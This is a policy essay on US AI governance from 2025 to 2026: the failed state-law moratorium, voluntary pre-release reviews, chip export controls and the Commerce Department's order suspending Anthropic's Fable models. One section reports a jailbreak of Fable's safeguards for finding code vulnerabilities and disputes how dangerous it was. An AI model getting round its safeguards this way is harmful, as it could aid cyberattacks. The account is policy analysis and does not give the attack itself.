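On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman, opened by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He cited Congress's 1998 ban on internet taxes as a precedent for keeping the states out of AI regulation. Cruz said the ban had lasted ten years, though Congress first set it at three.

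Axios (2025) summed up the witnesses' message as minimal regulation and maximum government support, and contrasted it with Sam Altman's request for AI regulation two years earlier. Cruz asked how much it would hurt America's chances to copy Europe and require companies to get approval before releasing a model. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed and warned against pre-approval "including at state levels".

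Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, pointed out that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval. When he asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. Milder measures also had more support than Cruz's question suggested. Three of the four witnesses said the country needed its standards agency, NIST, to set AI standards, while Altman said this could be helpful but was unnecessary.

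Smith gave the hearing's clearest definition of winning the race. He said the main factor would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", and noted that 78 percent of people live outside both China and the United States. By that definition, exports matter and so, as Smith said, does foreign customers' trust. But it is a weak reason to override state laws on deepfakes or children's chatbots, because those laws do not apply abroad and might make American products easier to trust.

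### The ten-year moratorium

Within weeks, Republicans in Congress were trying to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill and later tied it to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, so a state that kept its AI laws would lose the money. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported it.

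Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that supporters of the ban argued a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. Altman had told Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made the same argument. In August 2025 it helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, which promised to oppose policies that would let China overtake the United States in AI.

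But some people who worried about China still opposed the moratorium. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed it even though he had introduced a bill in January to cut American AI off from China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the *New York Times* that he sympathised with the worry about China but found a ten-year ban far too blunt. He wanted a federal law requiring labs to be open about their safety testing. According to Inside Privacy, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

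Cruz tried to save the measure by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The deal would have cut the period to five years and exempted some laws, including child protection laws and Tennessee's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Critics objected that states still could not have enforced rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies", IAPP reported. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

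The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Cruz had already withdrawn his compromise, blaming a list of opponents that included China, and he voted for the amendment himself. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators had little reason to defend a provision that its own sponsor had given up. Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Even so, the moratorium fails the second of the four tests, whether the policy followed. It was defeated despite the China argument and the support of the White House's technology advisers and several of the richest companies in the world.

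### The executive order and the 2026 bills

The administration then looked for ways around Congress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies not to send AI money to states with burdensome AI rules, though it also said the government should not interfere with prudent ones. To spread access to AI, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also calls for a financial market in computing power and for partnerships with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models and data. Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its own filing, but it still wanted transparency rules and strict export controls.

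After Republican leaders failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, citing a race with America's adversaries as a reason. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI had noted in its filing that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since that December and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

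The order may have mattered more as a threat. By May 2026 OpenAI was pushing for state-level regulation, and Semafor reported that the White House had approved the effort. If that is right, a company that had asked for protection from state laws was helping to write them, with permission from officials who had threatened to sue states over laws they disliked. Lawsuits and grants let a few people in the White House choose which state rules to tolerate. They would have less discretion if Congress had passed a ban.

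Congress tried again in June 2026 with a bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models, but not of laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion of damage. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the safety rules.

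The draft would be much better for the public than the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules. State attorneys general would help enforce it. But Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum just as new harms appeared. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

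Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard is possible.

### The order Trump postponed

Federal testing took a different course because it depended on one man. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities could have helped criminals attack critical infrastructure. The White House responded by drafting an order under which labs could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials negotiated over the wording for weeks and that OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated support. Sacks had left his White House post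 in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it.

Trump planned to sign the executive order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives present. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, he spoke to Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denies lobbying against the order. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make the testing compulsory. Trump called off the signing when some of the executives were already travelling to Washington.

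"We're leading China," Trump told reporters, and said he did not want to put that lead at risk. But a source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some in the industry also raised practical questions about why the Treasury would have a leading role in fixing security flaws, and whether companies could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. China was the president's public reason for postponing the order, but he might well have postponed it anyway.

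The delay lasted less than two weeks, and by 2 June Trump had signed an order that also set up voluntary reviews. An October Lawfare analysis reports that the government can ask for access up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The objectors had therefore cut the testing period by two thirds but had not stopped the policy.

The result is also hard to describe as a victory for the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models most worried officials, both supported the original order, while the owners of their competitors Meta and xAI reportedly fought it. The episode is better evidence of the influence that comes with access to the president, since a handful of people apparently undid in one night what several departments had spent weeks negotiating.

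### Who gains from fewer rules?

Anti-monopoly advocates argue that America can keep up with China without shielding its national champions. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made this case in a March 2024 speech. She argued that past antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T had made room for new American technology companies, and cited Boeing as a warning of what can happen to a champion without a domestic rival. A protected firm has less reason to improve, and a government that depends on it will hesitate to punish it. Competition among DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu in China supports her argument.

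The moratorium fits this critique only partly. It would have freed start-ups from state laws too, and complying with fifty sets of rules costs a small company a larger share of its budget. OpenAI's narrower requests, such as relief from laws like SB 1047, would have done more for the few leading firms. The moratorium would instead have concentrated legal authority, taking it from fifty state legislatures and leaving it with Congress, which had passed no comparable rules.

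Sacks and many advocates of open-source AI argue the reverse, that regulation entrenches the largest labs. A start-up may run out of money on the lawyers, auditors and months of delay that a big company can afford. Regulation can also shut out open developers, who cannot recall a model or monitor how people use it once they have published its weights. A law that required either would leave the market to closed labs. This is regulatory capture, and some suspicion of it is reasonable when companies ask for regulation of their own industry.

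Amodei published a legislative plan in his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wants frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

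The plan is aimed at frontier labs and would spare most small companies the cost of complying, so it would do little to shield large labs from small competitors, which is how regulatory capture usually works. The waiting period would also hurt the lab with the strongest model most, and that has often been Anthropic. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for a rule that gave its rivals two or three months to catch up.

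But Sacks's charge has some merit. Anthropic already does much of the testing that the law would require, so compliance would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. A new company could grow freely until it approached the frontier and then face evaluators, waiting periods and possibly a ban on its next training run. Open-source developers would be most at risk, particularly if the government treated publishing model weights as a risk in itself. Whether the plan entrenched established labs would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how it treated open models.

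Amodei's proposal would put a real check on the labs, but it would also give officials more power. Someone in government would decide which training was too risky, and could use that authority against a company the president disliked. That authority would need checks of its own, such as clear criteria and appeals to a court.

### Voters and officials

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND read this as a "resounding yes" to a must-win competition, but respondents were not asked what they would give up to win.

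Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm with a question answered in words. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat, and 22 percent not too or not at all. Fifty-four percent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Thirty-six percent of those surveyed thought China was ahead, while 12 percent thought the United States was.

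In a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, the polling firm Change Research made respondents choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm's summary gives neither the percentages nor the exact wording, which matters a good deal in a forced choice. Still, its survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had a similar result, and also found majority support for slowing China's AI development. Many voters evidently want both safety and a lead over China, and choose safety when they have to pick.

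An older experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested the race argument by showing some respondents a short article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article did little to change their views. The only message with a clear effect was a warning, with a quotation from Musk, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. It reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. However, the researchers had told everyone, including people who saw no article, that an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that an extra argument for racing persuaded few people, but it does not show how much the idea of a race had already influenced respondents' views.

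This evidence suggests that the race framing influences officials more than voters, and some officials more than others. A ban on state laws failed in Congress, where it needed a majority and members had to answer to governors, parents and voters at home. The testing order needed only the president's signature, and a few well-placed people could reach him the night before.

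## Export controls and official power over AI companies

Export controls require a government licence before certain technology can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They give American officials more direct power over AI companies than any other part of China policy, because an official can grant, refuse or attach conditions to each licence. The US government first used them in AI to keep the best chips out of China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models, and Americans as well as foreigners lost access.

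### The chip controls and the diffusion rule

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, which officials would refuse by default, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, so restricting them was a way to slow Chinese AI without policing research. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the aim as "kneecapping China's development of AI".

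Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had spoken more diplomatically, telling a Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) summit that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Biden often described world politics as a contest between democracies and autocracies. On that view, an American lead in AI also protected other democracies, while a Chinese lead would strengthen a government that already used technology to watch its citizens.

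A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the licensing system to the whole world with its AI diffusion rule. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most other countries faced caps. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list for the first time.

Critics said the rule favoured the large American cloud companies. These companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in capped countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. Smaller or foreign operators had to compete for what the caps allowed. But Microsoft asked the Trump administration to remove the caps, warning that they would push customers towards China, and Oracle attacked the whole rule.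 The rule would probably have strengthened the largest cloud firms against smaller competitors abroad while shrinking the market for all of them.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities including a stricter worldwide system without tiers and narrower controls on places known for chip smuggling.

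### Amodei and Huang on selling to China

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants strict chip controls. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. In a June essay quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Amodei also argued that the US government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

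Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also cites American leadership, but as a reason to oppose strict controls. Fortune's *Nvidia CEO blasts Trump policy then praises Trump's vision* (2025) reported his warning that they could "drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals". In July 2025 he met Trump in the Oval Office. According to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, he argued that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving the Chinese market to local firms was a grave mistake.

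Both men's companies would profit from the policies they recommend. Anthropic sells models and buys chips, so chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors without reducing its own sales. Nvidia said a single new restriction would cost it $10.5 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025.

The evidence on who is right is mixed. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success showed the controls had failed, either because Chinese labs could manage without American chips or because they had obtained them anyway. But controls can slow a country without stopping it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Smuggling on that scale is a serious failure of enforcement, but it also suggests that Chinese firms still badly want Nvidia's chips, years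 after the controls were supposed to drive them to local suppliers.

### The terms of Nvidia's sales

The Trump administration has changed its policy on these sales more than once. In 2025 its Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules, then reversed the decision within days of Huang's visit to the Oval Office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark so offended officials in Beijing that they told developers not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of any Nvidia chip.

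In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department would review applications case by case, and the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Regulators have since let almost 900,000 advanced chips go to China, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*. The approved buyers included the carmaker BYD and the technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as tied to China's military. Regulators also cleared sales to a company whose registered address turned out to be empty.

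Case-by-case review of export applications, combined with a revenue share for the government, gives officials more power over companies than a ban would. When officials refuse nearly every application, a company has little to gain by courting them. Under case-by-case review, their goodwill is worth billions of dollars. The revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, though it is hard to see how the payment makes them any safer.

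Some in Congress want to take back part of that discretion. A House committee has advanced a bill that would give lawmakers 30 days to review and block sales of key chips to China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia snubbed from Trump China trip to avoid awkward conversations*. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the joke was that "Jensen wants us to trust the CCP".

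### The order against Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. Anthropic went to court, and the case was still going on when the Commerce Department applied export controls to the company, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

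Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. It is built on Mythos 5, a model with stronger hacking abilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. David Sacks says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

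At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell who was American. Customers did not have to state their nationality to open an account, and anyone can disguise their location with a commercial privacy service. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had switched off both models for everyone by midnight.

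Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", mainly large American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable stayed offline. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported. Access resumed on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

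### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The security case for the order is that Fable was publicly available and someone had found a way to use it for cyberattacks. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its refusal to address the problem had destroyed trust.

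Anthropic gives a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It adds that testers from the American and British governments and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argues that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no lab could release a new model.

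Both accounts come from interested parties. A security researcher who reviewed the findings told reporters that the prompts were questions "normal defenders would ask AI", which supports Anthropic's account. But Amazon had good reason not to raise a false alarm, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, strongly criticises the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* but accepts that another administration might have done the same.

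The choice of target is harder to defend. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A different department issued the order and lifted it within three weeks, so his remark does not prove retaliation. But nobody outside the dispute could rule it out, because that department had published no criteria for judging a model too dangerous. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating such risks, which leaves officials with only blunt tools.

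### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but according to Just Security, it had never written one this broad.

Lutnick cited a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But his restrictions applied to people from every country, and he did not say which military uses he had in mind. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

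More fundamentally, using a model may not be an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count. But an ordinary user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as a release, particularly because the department has classified cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

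The government could reply that a model's answers can give the model away. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. But the same rules exempt compiled programs, even though skilled engineers can, with a lot of work, work out the source code from them. It would be odd to count a model's answers as a release because someone might use them to copy the model, but not to count a compiled program as one for the same reason.

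Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreigner, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. He also observes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The House vote was 369 to 22, but the Senate had not passed the bill by early December.

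A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. But a lab that receives such a letter has to decide within hours, before the courts rule on the legal theory, whether to obey or risk prosecution. Even an order with a weak legal basis can therefore lead a lab to withdraw a model from the market.

### From voluntary reviews to licensing

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary reviews, which said it did not create a licensing requirement. In practice, the government still influenced when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. OpenAI had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

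Anthropic initially chose which companies could try its Mythos models first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that government officials would now make these choices, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

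In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models, but it was still keeping the framework secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and who had seen it. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one. He warns that a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule forbids it.

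Analysts with different politics reached similar conclusions. R Street called the order on Fable exactly the preclearance that Trump had just disclaimed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. The evidence for a lasting system is thinner than these descriptions suggest, since it rests on one order that the government withdrew and one request that OpenAI accepted. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. If labs keep that case in mind, they may comply with requests without the government having to issue many more orders.

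Power has moved from the labs to officials. The executives who used to decide who got a new model were also a small, unelected group. But each lab decided only about its own models, so a customer Anthropic refused could try OpenAI. Now the same few officials can influence access to both companies' models.

### Allies' dependence on American models

Lutnick's order treated allies the same as adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, but British users received no exemption. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, organisations in the United States got access first.

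Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The European Union had started a programme to reduce its reliance on foreign technology earlier that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said before the order that Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or country. The order was a much clearer example of that risk than any she had when she spoke. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, warned against reading the order as a deliberate attack on Europe. That is reasonable, but a hospital or ministry that loses access to a model has the same problem whatever Washington intended.

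The order also worked against Trump's plan to spread American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the order made the strategy behind the government's AI export programme irrelevant. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects some foreign customers to keep Chinese models as a backup, particularly open ones they can run themselves. But he adds that no other country builds enough data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider. For now, allies cannot easily end their dependence on American AI.

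### Huang's return to Nvidia

Officials can also influence a company without giving it an order. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and the next week the chair said the board did not intend to reinstate him. The board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia disclosed in its announcement that the directors had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no national security risk.

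Trump claimed that he had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, telling CNBC, "I convinced them" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He had written that the country needed Huang at Nvidia for the sake of its economy. Nvidia was among his three largest individual shareholdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, though the White House says outside advisers manage his investments without his direction.

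The announcement confirms that officials influenced the decision, but only Trump's word supports the claim that he settled it. The board also had commercial reasons to want Huang back, as the share price rose 34 percent that day. Nvidia needs the government's permission for every advanced chip it sells to China. Nobody has reported that licences came up in the discussions, but needing them gives the board an obvious reason to take the president's wishes seriously.

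### How much the race explains

Trump treated Nvidia as a national champion whose choice of chief executive was the president's business, and he did not justify his help for Huang mainly by the race with China. The race helped Nvidia become a national champion, but so did the company's enormous share of the stock market's value.

In Anthropic's case, the race with China explains how officials acted better than why. American officials had developed the "is informed" letter into an AI policy tool largely by using it on chips for China. Sacks, however, was worried about what anyone might do with a jailbroken Fable, and an American criminal could have misused it as easily as a Chinese spy. Officials would probably have been just as alarmed without a Chinese rival, but they might have had to ask Congress for the power to act so quickly.

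The order's opponents also invoked the AI race. R Street argued that the United States could not win if its leading labs were subject to "the political whims of the executive branch". The risk-analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The White House replied that America was far ahead in the "global AI race" and that Trump would keep it there.

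The administration's framework that came out of the dispute does little about Chinese AI because it leaves out open models, and most of China's best models are open. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American labs have to negotiate their releases with Washington, while Moonshot AI and Alibaba can publish theirs without asking.
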